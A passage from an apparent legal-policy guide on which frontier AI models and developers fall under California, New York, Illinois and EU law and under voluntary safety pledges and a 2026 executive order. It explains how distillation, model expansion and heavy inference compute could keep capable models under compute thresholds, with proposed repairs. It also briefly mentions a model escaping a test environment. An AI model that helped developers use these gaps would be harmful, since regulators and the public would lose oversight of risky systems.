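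If the second company doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses the relevant legal threshold in its place. The test then becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Under this test, the company that used 10^25 operations would be a provider, even though it did the same work. Anyone planning heavy fine-tuning therefore has a good reason to get the original developer's compute figure in writing.

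A new provider's technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only its own modification. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and take on the heavier safety duties.

The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute, so a fixed number would treat the same modification differently depending on the model's size. The Commission admits that few modifications currently meet the one-third test. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, cite research in which further training drastically improved a model's performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the pre-training compute, which is too little to meet that test.

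Suppose the original developer publishes the example model's weights, and a start-up fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations. The result is a frontier model under SB 53, because the compute total includes the original training run. But the law has no special rule for deciding whether a second company, such as the start-up, is a frontier developer.

The statute's definition suggests that the start-up isn't a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a person who trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. The start-up used a hundredth of the threshold. If everyone who trained a frontier model were a frontier developer, the words about the person's own compute would add nothing. Excluding the start-up also fits the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies.

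A lawyer could still argue the opposite, because the Act measures the person's compute against the "technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, and those specifications include the original run. On this view, the whole total counts as the start-up's when it modifies the model. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the compute count as cumulative, but that doesn't settle whether one company's compute counts against another.

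The narrower reading, under which the start-up is not a frontier developer, is more convincing. Pistillo and Villalobos found that in December 2024 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models. If a similarly popular model were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the broader reading could turn thousands of hobbyists into frontier developers.

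Under the narrower reading, however, a frontier model could have no frontier developer. If one company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another added 3 × 10^25, the result would be a frontier model at 1.1 × 10^26, but neither company would have used enough compute to be a frontier developer. The Commission's test would make the second company a provider, because 3 × 10^25 is more than a third of 8 × 10^25. New York copied California's wording and has the same problem.

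The vetoed SB 1047 addressed modified models more directly. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. For the example model, that compute threshold is close to the Commission's one-third threshold. But the rule would have applied only if the starting model was covered, so it wouldn't have closed this gap either.

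### Distilled models

A distilled model, or "student", learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. The student can have entirely new weights, so it is hard to call it a modified version of the teacher.

New York's original RAISE Act covered some distilled models. The New York State Senate's text defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of more than $100 million, or one made by distilling such a model with more than $5 million of compute. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, $5 million bought about 7 × 10^24 operations, about a fourteenth of the main compute threshold.

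The distillation clause still had loopholes. The bill as introduced, also published by the New York State Senate, defined distillation as a supervised learning technique that produces a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have argued that its student model was noticeably weaker than the teacher, or that it had used reinforcement learning instead. The clause also applied only to students of a model above the main threshold. A company could have distilled a small student that cost too little to be covered, then used it to train a more expensive model that would have fallen outside the clause.

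Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost test. A student model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is therefore no longer covered, however capable it is.

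EU rules might still cover that student model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private training data, though not the compute used to train the teacher. If the example model generated 10^13 tokens for the student, that would add 8 × 10^24 operations and bring the student's total to 1.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold.

### Loopholes and proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos examine four kinds of technique that could keep a capable model below a compute threshold. They wrote about Executive Order 14110, the EU AI Act and SB 1047. Current state laws have since closed part of this loophole.

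| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed repair | California and New York definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning of a model below the threshold | None, but a law might not add the stages together | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute | Count all fine-tuning |
| Reusing a model to train another, as in distillation | Up to about 10-fold | Cover every student of a covered teacher, or divide the threshold by ten | Don't mention it |
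| Expanding a trained model with new, untrained parameters | 20 to 76 per cent | Lower the threshold to 5 × 10^25, or to 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | Probably count both stages, but make no allowance for the saving |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute for each answer | About 100-fold | Add an equivalent amount to the training total | Don't count it |

Their figure of 15 per cent comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's errors from the compute used to train it. About 14.4 per cent more compute reduces the model's error measure by 2 per cent, roughly the smallest improvement that researchers can reliably distinguish from chance. Pistillo and Villalobos rounded this up to exclude ordinary fine-tuning, which often adjusts a model's behaviour without giving it new general abilities. In the worked example, reinforcement learning took about 10 per cent of the pre-training compute,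 so if the rule applied to reinforcement learning too, the model would fall below the threshold that it crosses under state law. Counting all training compute is stricter and avoids arguments about which training produced new abilities.

The tenfold saving from model reuse is less certain. It rests partly on a result in which reinforcement-learning agents matched agents trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps. In the language-model experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models needed 60 per cent less compute, only a 2.5-fold saving. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most of these experiments weren't designed to measure compute savings. A regulator should treat tenfold as a high estimate.

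They also describe a company that trains a powerful teacher, never releases it, and sells only a student below the threshold. Under SB 53, the company must report critical safety incidents involving the unreleased teacher. But the student isn't a frontier model and needs no transparency report, so customers may never see a report on the product they use. Covering every student of a covered teacher would fix this, but without a minimum size the rule would also apply to tiny models made for phones.

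The proposal on inference is the hardest to apply. If a model took 10^24 operations to train and its developer allowed a thousand times the usual compute for each answer, Pistillo and Villalobos would treat it as a model trained with about 10^26. They concede that using this much compute per answer may be too expensive to be a common way to avoid the law, and that the conversion from inference compute to training compute differs for mathematics and programming. A more basic difficulty is that a developer can change the amount of compute per answer at any time, or let customers choose it, so the same model could move in and out of coverage from day to day.

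A May 2024 draft of SB 1047 would also have covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This could have dealt with several of these techniques at once, but developers and officials would have had to agree on which benchmarks to use. The final bill dropped that provision.

### Estimates from outside the company

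Analysts outside a company use the same formulas with much less information. Suppose they know that a developer owns 50,000 H100 chips, but not how long the training lasted or how efficiently it ran. If they assume 30 to 90 days of training at 30 to 50 per cent utilisation, their estimate ranges from 3.8 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 operations, so they can't tell whether the model is above the state threshold.

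Published claims about how many models exceed 10^26 contradict each other, mostly because they were made at different times. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote that no known model did, based on Epoch AI's database from 30 December 2024. That stopped being true with Grok 3 in February 2025, and the Epoch AI list that CSIS consulted in May 2026 had three such models.

All three came out in 2025, but the absence of any 2026 model is weak evidence that developers have stopped training such models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and the figures CSIS gave for May 2026 add up to about 18, though the two counts may use different versions of Epoch AI's data. But large training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so missing estimates are a more likely explanation than a sudden halt. Epoch AI can't reliably estimate the training compute of a closed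 model if the developer publishes neither the model's size and training data nor the chips and time used to train it.

The laws do little to fill this gap for the public. A developer that notifies the Commission because its model meets the compute threshold must give its estimate of training compute to two significant figures, but the notice goes to the Commission rather than the public. SB 53 doesn't list training compute among the contents of a transparency report. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered. Requiring developers to publish the compute figure would be a simple first step.

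## Deciding whether a law covers a model and its developer

Once a company has estimated its training compute, it can work out which laws apply. The three state laws use nearly the same tests, so a company can check them together, noting the few differences in wording. The EU AI Act uses different tests and needs a separate check.

### The order of questions under the state laws

1. Is the model a foundation model?
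2. Does training it take more than 10^26 operations?
3. Has this company trained it, or begun to?
4. Did the company and its affiliates together have more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year?
5. Does the model have whatever connection to the state the law requires?
6. Does an exemption apply?
7. Has the duty in question taken effect?

If the answer to question 1, 2, 3 or 5 is no, that state's law doesn't apply to the model. If only the answer to question 4 is no, the law still applies, but the company has fewer duties because it counts as a frontier developer rather than a large frontier developer.

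California's definitions are in a chapter of the Business and Professions Code that starts at section 22757.10, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). New York's are in article 44-B of the General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote. Illinois's are in the Illinois General Assembly's Public Act 104-0538.

### The model and the company that trained it

To count as a foundation model, a model must have broad training data, general output and adaptability to many tasks. A general chatbot meets all three conditions, but a weather model fails the last two, however much compute its training used.

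A coding assistant is harder to classify. Suppose a company trains a model on text and code from across the internet but sells it only to programmers. The definition applies to the model rather than the product. If the model can also draft letters and explain contracts, selling it only to programmers probably won't keep it outside the law, even if the company says it designed the model for one purpose.

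A company that plans to use more than 10^26 operations to train a model should assume that Illinois covers it from the first day of training, as California and New York do. Those two states count compute that a developer intends to use, but Illinois left out the words about intention. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" with enough computing power. A lawyer could argue that no frontier model exists until the running total passes 10^26, so the company isn't a frontier developer before then. But nobody can initiate the training of a model that has already passed the threshold, so the word "initiates" would have almost no effect under that reading.

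In New York and Illinois, "person" includes joint ventures and any "group of persons acting in concert", so two companies that agree to split a large training run could count as one developer. This reduces the cases in which a frontier model has no frontier developer, but such cases can still arise when a second company takes a published model and trains it further on its own.

Because the definitions depend on training, how a model changes hands matters. If a company buys the start-up that trained a model, the start-up is still the developer and now has a parent whose revenue counts. If the company buys only the weights, on the wording it isn't a frontier developer unless it then trains the model with enough compute of its own. A court might well not accept that result. New York requires a new disclosure statement when ownership of a frontier model changes, which suggests that legislators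 expected somebody to stay responsible, but the definition doesn't say that the buyer takes over the seller's status.

### Revenue and affiliates

An affiliate is any person who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller. New York and Illinois use identical wording. Because "person" includes an individual, two companies controlled by the same individual are affiliates even without a parent company.

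Neither law defines control. American securities rules define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, through votes, contracts or otherwise, and a court might adopt that definition. Under it, an investor with 40 per cent of the shares that appoints most of the directors would probably be an affiliate, while one with 30 per cent and no say over the board probably would not. Start-ups that depend on a single large investor should settle early whether that investor is an affiliate, because the answer can decide which tier they are in.

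The test uses gross revenue, so a company that makes a loss can still meet it. The definition doesn't limit revenue to sales of AI or sales within the state. The test covers the previous calendar year, so a company whose accounts run from July to June has to recalculate its revenue. A start-up whose 2027 revenue passes $500 million in August becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028. If its 2028 revenue is below $500 million, it stops being one on 1 January 2029.

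It is less clear how the revenue test applies when a developer is acquired in the middle of a year. Suppose a group with $2 billion of revenue in 2026 buys a start-up in June 2027. On one reading, the group's 2026 revenue counts toward the start-up's total at once. On another, only the revenue of companies that were already its affiliates in 2026 counts, and the start-up has until January 2028. The first reading fits the text better, because the definition covers a developer "together with its affiliates" and doesn't require them to have been affiliates during the earlier year. The start-up should therefore have its framework, and in New York its disclosure statement, ready on the day the sale closes.

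### Connection to the state

New York's Act applies only to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The statute defines "deploy" but not "operating". A model that runs in a Texas data centre and answers questions from a Manhattan law firm meets the test, because its developer has made it available to a third party in New York. A model that no outsider can use might still meet the test if staff in a New York office work on it or use it every day. A company could stay outside the Act by keeping development elsewhere and blocking New York users, though few developers of large models would want to lose those customers.

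The test applies to each model separately. If a developer has one model on sale in New York and another that has never had any connection to the state, it has duties there only for the first.

New York's Act applies only to models with a link to the state. Illinois's law uses nearly the same phrase but, contrary to what summaries of the law suggest, only in the section that requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill had no general clause limiting the whole Act in this way. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention California.

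That doesn't give either law worldwide reach. American courts usually presume that a state legislature is regulating only what happens in its own state unless it says otherwise, and the federal Constitution also limits how far state laws can reach. But unlike New York's definitions, those in Illinois and California contain no sentence that a company could cite to show it is excluded. The company would have to argue that the law doesn't apply to it, and a developer that sells to customers in the state would have a weak case.

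### Exemptions and effective dates

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are engaging in academic research on AI models. It also exempts the Empire AI consortium, a research computing project, and a related institute. The academic exemption depends on what the university is doing with the model. If it trains a model for research and then licenses it to businesses, the licensing is hard to describe as academic research. A university in Massachusetts that offers a frontier model in New York is not exempt, and neither is a company that professors set up to sell their work.

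The Illinois bill has no academic exemption, but its definition of "deploy" leaves out access given mainly for research. A university there could therefore share a frontier model with other researchers without having to publish a transparency report. The university would still be a frontier developer and have to report a critical safety incident.

None of the three laws excludes models with freely downloadable weights from its core definitions. The New York and Illinois laws define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, so publishing the weights counts as deployment under both.

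Federal rules may eventually replace some state duties. New York's office can approve a federal standard for incident reporting, and Illinois can approve federal rules that would satisfy its whole Act, as long as they include independent audits. A developer that follows approved federal rules instead is still covered by the state law. It must declare that it is following them, and breaking them then counts as breaking the state law.

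California's Act is already in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes many of the main Illinois duties as beginning in 2028, but the Act gives that date only for the frontier AI framework and the audit. It sets no separate start date for transparency reports, incident reports or summaries of internal-use risk, so companies should expect to comply with those provisions from the start of 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules also begin then.

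### How New York came to use California's definitions

The New York Legislature's original bill, passed in June 2025, used spending to decide who was covered. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the bill applied a $100 million cost test to the model and a second test to the company. A company was a "large developer" if it had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The duties fell on large developers, and there was no lower tier.

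Governor Hochul objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Davis Polk says she approved it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature formally pass agreed amendments. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the amending bill was introduced on 6 January 2026 and passed the second chamber on 11 March. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that uses California's compute and revenue thresholds.

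The amendment increased some developers' duties and reduced others'. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $84 million. The original Act would not have covered this model, but the amended Act does, and the developer must publish a transparency report and report incidents even if it has almost no revenue. A start-up that spent $140 million on training but earned only $80 million would have had every duty under the original Act and now has only the basic ones.

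The original test used spending on frontier training, which identifies the companies most likely to build something dangerous better than revenue does. But revenue is easier to check, and a developer can now use one set of definitions in all three states. For a law that mainly requires disclosure, the change was probably a reasonable tradeoff.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of its revenue or where it has its offices.

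A company should first decide whether its model is general-purpose. Under the Act's definition, such a model must show significant generality, be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for use in many other systems. Because people could reasonably disagree about whether a model meets these criteria, the European Commission's guidelines add an indicative test, which a model meets if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The test can include models that don't meet the definition and miss models that do, and the definition prevails when they conflict. For example, a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose, even if training it took ten times the threshold.

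The company must then determine whether it is placing the model on the market. It is doing so if it sells European customers access to the model or sells a product in Europe that contains it. The Act's recitals, which explain its provisions, exclude a model used only for internal processes, provided that this use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A bank that used its own model to decide on loans couldn't rely on this exclusion.

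The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. Those two weeks can begin before training has finished, because developers plan large runs in advance.

The provider can use the notification to contest the presumption. Until the Commission accepts its argument, the provider should treat the model as having systemic risk. The provider must prove its case, which will be hard for a company with a general chatbot far above the threshold.

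The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 based on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment, but no earlier than six months after the designation and only with new reasons.

Providers of open-source models have a partial exemption. They don't have to prepare technical documentation for officials or information for companies building on the model if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and they publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

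Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these rules apply from 2 August 2025. Providers of models placed on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, so a company that depends on one of these dates should check the amended text.

### One model in the hands of three companies

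Suppose a developer trains a general chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases it in March 2027 to customers in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. At Heim and Koessler's price, the compute would cost about $140 million. The revenue figures below are for 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Company with $600 million | Independent start-up with $80 million | Same start-up, owned by a group with $2 billion |
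|---|---|---|---|
| California | Large frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
| New York, as amended | Large frontier developer; must register | Frontier developer; no registration | Large frontier developer; must register |
| New York, original test (never took effect) | Large developer | Large developer | Large developer |
| Illinois | Large frontier developer; must register; framework and audit from 2028 | Frontier developer; no registration | Large frontier developer; must register; framework and audit from 2028 |
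| European Union | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Provider of a model with systemic risk |

The last two columns show a start-up with the same model, staff and safety practices but different owners. Yet in all three states, only the version in the last column must publish a safety framework. One argument for this is that a start-up in a rich group can afford more compliance work. But the independent start-up could be more dangerous, and the states would know less about it.

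A developer's duties under EU law don't depend on who owns it. An independent start-up that has few duties under California or New York law has the full set under EU law, which will often be the most demanding law that a small developer of a large model faces.

If the developer kept the chatbot for its own engineers instead of releasing it, the three state classifications would stay the same, as long as the model was still partly developed or operating in New York. The EU result could change, because the company might no longer be placing anything on the market.

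### Mistakes that change the answer

A company should take its definitions from the statute, because secondary sources can misstate them. The easiest mistake is to assume that a law covers only developers above the $500 million threshold. CSIS made this mistake with California's law, and The Paypers and Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) make it with New York's. Mondaq expected start-ups to fall outside the New York Act under both the original and the amended definitions. Infobae's wording for the compute threshold would also normally mean 10^32 operations in Spanish, which is a million times too high.

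Ignoring affiliates leads to the opposite problem. The start-up's finance department may conclude from its own $80 million that it is far below the revenue threshold, without asking what the parent company's other businesses earn. Lawyers handling an acquisition should check this before closing, because the buyer's revenue can move the start-up into the upper tier even if its model doesn't change.

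Some companies will wait until release to check the law, and by then they may have been in breach for months. For example, suppose a large frontier developer starts training in New York on 1 February 2027 and files its disclosure statement only when it releases the model on 1 August. It will have gone 181 days without one, and at $1,000 a day the penalty could reach $181,000.

Whether a law covers a company and its models depends very little on where the company is headquartered. National Law Review points out that an out-of-state headquarters doesn't by itself take a company outside New York's Act, and the EU Act expressly covers providers established elsewhere. Conversely, New York's Act would not cover a model that a New York company develops, deploys and operates entirely outside the state.

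National Law Review recommends that a company write a coverage memorandum recording how it classified the model, its compute assumptions, its affiliates' revenue, its connections to New York and any exemption it relies on. With small additions, the same memorandum would also work for the other states. It should be dated, because almost every entry can change. The revenue figure changes each January, the compute total grows with each round of reinforcement learning, and the list of affiliates changes with each acquisition.

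### Registration in New York

New York has given companies more practical guidance on registration than on any other part of its coverage rules. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services, runs registration. The Paypers reports that the state has opened a registration portal and names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies that must use it.

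The statute, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) reproduces, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and National Law Review describes the Department as directing companies to register by that day. But Hochul said on 21 September 2026 that large developers would have to register from November, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* repeated this. This probably means that companies could begin filing before the new year and that the legal duty starts on 1 January. A company already running a frontier model in New York needs to have filed by then, because the law has no grace period.

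The disclosure statement identifies the developer, every name it does business under, its principal address and each office it has in New York. A private company must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it or did in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the list includes only owners of 50 per cent or more. These disclosure thresholds don't define an affiliate, so the revenue of a 5 per cent shareholder with no control doesn't count towards the developer's.

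The statement lasts two years at most. The developer must renew it earlier if the model changes owner or if anything material in the statement changes. A new 5 per cent shareholder in a private company would probably count as a material change. Large developers also share the cost of running the Act. Illinois copied most of this, but its statements last one year and go to the state's emergency management agency.

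The Department has also settled when large developers must send their summaries of internal-use risk. The deadline is 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review, unless the office agrees to another schedule. For the first quarter of 2027, the deadline is 30 April.

Enforcement is less clear, as a spokesperson declined to tell The Paypers how the state would act against companies that fail to register. The statute lets DIGIT impose a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, or $365,000 for a full year. That is about 0.06 per cent of annual sales for the company with $600 million of revenue. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to transmit a required document, and a disclosure statement may well count as a required document.

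The daily penalty also has a drafting flaw. It applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, but the Act defines only large frontier developers, not large frontier models. Illinois copied the phrase. A company could argue that it is unclear who is subject to the penalty. A court would probably apply it to large frontier developers, because the same sentence refers to the statement "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from them.

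Even with the deadlines and forms set, a company still has to decide for itself whether it is a large frontier developer. It has to decide how to count its compute, who controls it, and whether a model that only its own engineers use is "operating" in New York. DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to answer these questions. Until it does, a company close to one of these legal boundaries would do better to file. Filing unnecessarily means some paperwork, a share of the office's expenses and a place on the public list, while wrongly deciding not to file can lead to a daily penalty and a dispute with the Attorney General.

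## Reading which systems a voluntary commitment covers

A company that signs a voluntary pledge usually decides which of its models the pledge covers, and no agency reviews that decision. Most pledges use the word "frontier" without the threshold of 10^26 operations that the state laws attach to it, and few set any compute threshold. A model can therefore count as a frontier model under California law but not under its developer's own policy.

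### How to read a scope clause

Four points settle most cases:

1. What is the defined term? Find the word the pledge uses for covered models and look for its definition, which may be in a footnote. If there is no definition, the company has room to choose one later.
2. What triggers the duty? In a pledge it may be a planned release or a jump in capability, and different promises can have different triggers.
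3. Does the pledge reach models that the company only uses internally? A promise about "releases" or "launches" usually doesn't.
4. Who decides doubtful cases? If the pledge names nobody, the company decides.

A company can change its own policy at any time, so the reader also needs the version that was in force on the day the model was released.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and eight more joined that September. Commitments about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of models already released, along with DALL-E 2 for images.

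"Current" could mean July 2023 or the day of each new release. On the first reading, the threshold stays at about the level of GPT-4, and by 2026 even many small, cheap models are above it. On the second, the threshold moves, and the pledge covers only a model that beats every rival's, so a company with the second-best model would have no obligations under it. The list of named models supports the first reading, although the signatories probably didn't expect to be testing modest models under the pledge three years later.

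The promises also applied to different models. Companies promised outside testing and a published report for major public releases. They promised to protect the weights of unreleased models too, so a model that stayed inside the company was covered by the security promise and few others.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 define their scope in a footnote. They cover general-purpose models or systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed ...". Because a model only has to match the most advanced ones, several companies can have frontier models at the same time. The test is relative, so the threshold rises as the most advanced models improve.

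The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The commitments can therefore cover a model that is still being trained, but each company judges when those earlier assessments are appropriate. The commitments also give nobody else the power to decide whether a model is at the frontier.

### Three company frameworks

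The Seoul signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks. These have more detailed scope clauses than the pledges, and the clauses differ a good deal from one framework to another.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework applies to a new or updated deployment that has "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" if no existing safeguards report addresses its risks. Its examples include frontier models meant for outside customers and distilled models with unexpected jumps in capability. It also lists agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they are significant and substantially advance the frontier. Someone has to judge that chance before the full tests are done. An internal safety group advises on such questions, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

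Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment of any model that was "notably more capable" than the last one the company had fully assessed. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If the last assessed model had an effective compute of 5 × 10^25, the compute threshold for the next assessment was 2 × 10^26. The test didn't depend on release, so it could cover an internal model.

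Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a thorough rewrite based on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. It withdrew Anthropic's earlier promise to pause development whenever the company lacked adequate safeguards. The fourfold test comes from an older version and is no longer Anthropic's policy.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". When a model reaches one of these levels, Google DeepMind reviews the safety case before an external launch. The 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use, but only for models that reach the levels concerned with automating AI research.

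Whether a commitment covers the San Francisco company's internal-only model depends on the commitment's wording. Google DeepMind's clause would cover the model if it were good enough at AI research and widely used. OpenAI's would cover it if it were a significant agent that advanced the capability frontier. Neither clause would clearly cover a weaker internal model that was unusually good at biology.

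### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (Hindustan Times) gives the accord's full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The chief executive of Microsoft and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

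The Accord is addressed to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" but apparently doesn't define frontier models. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, puts the document's length at 308 words. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of them, and the quoted text contains no definition, threshold or example.

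A company that rents a model and builds a product on it deploys the model but doesn't train it, so the Accord, read literally, doesn't address that company. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reads the wording more broadly and treats it as an open question whether the many companies that only deploy models will adopt the Accord.

The Accord may cover more than a signatory's best models. Each signatory agreed to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment" and to ensure that "its models" don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Neither phrase repeats the word "frontier" from the opening sentence. Read naturally, those words cover a small model that escaped from a test environment and a large model that the company never released. A company could reply that the opening sentence limits everything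 after it to frontier models. But the broader reading better fits a promise about hacking, because the harm doesn't depend on whether the model is the company's best.

The four layers of control are internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts in their development process, but the quoted text mentions only "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

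Readers also disagree about how firmly the companies bound themselves. AI Central says that the Accord uses "should" throughout, but The Western Journal quotes its closing words as "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is a promise, though nobody can enforce it directly. Trump called it morally binding, and Mascellino notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements.

Nobody outside the companies decides what counts as a frontier model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, but the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and could agree on a definition there. An executive order Trump signed the same day called for a proposed federal definition of "super intelligence" within 60 days, or by 28 November. That definition might not settle what "frontier models" means, since the two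 terms need not cover the same systems.

Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that its drafters knew voluntary pledges "alone would not be enough". The 2026 Accord is vaguer about which systems it covers than the 2023 pledge, which at least named the models to compare against.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

The federal government has a separate programme for examining models before release, which also leaves companies free to stay out. Its legal text is short and public. As printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 works like this:

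1. Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), consulting others, develop a classified benchmarking process for AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities".
2. The Director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer that wants to take part can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold.
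4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can improve their defences early.

The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but is poor at hacking wouldn't meet it. A model trained with far less than 10^26 operations could meet it if it were good enough at hacking. California's law and the federal order can therefore use "frontier model" for two sets of systems that only partly overlap.

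The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. It assigns "such a determination" to the NSA Director, but the preceding sentence is about determining the threshold, so the phrase may refer only to that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the order as having the Director both set the standard and judge models against it, and objects that nobody outside would catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres with cybersecurity experience assess models, while government agencies keep the final decision. The order has no appeal procedure and states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government. Under the EU Act, by contrast, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months.

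The 30 days count back from the planned release to trusted partners, who may get the model before the public does. If partners have it for two weeks before a general launch, government access can begin 44 days before that launch. In Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the venture capitalist and former White House adviser David Sacks said an earlier draft would have allowed a 90-day review. Sacks also said the order's drafters meant calendar days.

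Because the review period depends on a planned release, a model that the developer plans to use only internally has no review period. The developer could still ask whether such a model meets the threshold, but the order contains no request to hand the model over.

### No licensing power, but other powers

Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. Several critics think the government has created such a requirement in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written in late June, pointed out that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be going only to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has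 Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

The text of the order is more compatible with these critics' view than it first seems. Section 3(c) limits only what that section authorises and leaves every other federal power unchanged. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the government shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days through an export control order, which rests on different legal authority. So a developer can decline the 30-day review without breaking Executive Order 14409, but it can't assume that the government has no other way to delay its model. The two episodes show that companies face pressure, but not that the order itself requires anyone's permission.

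### A framework nobody outside has read

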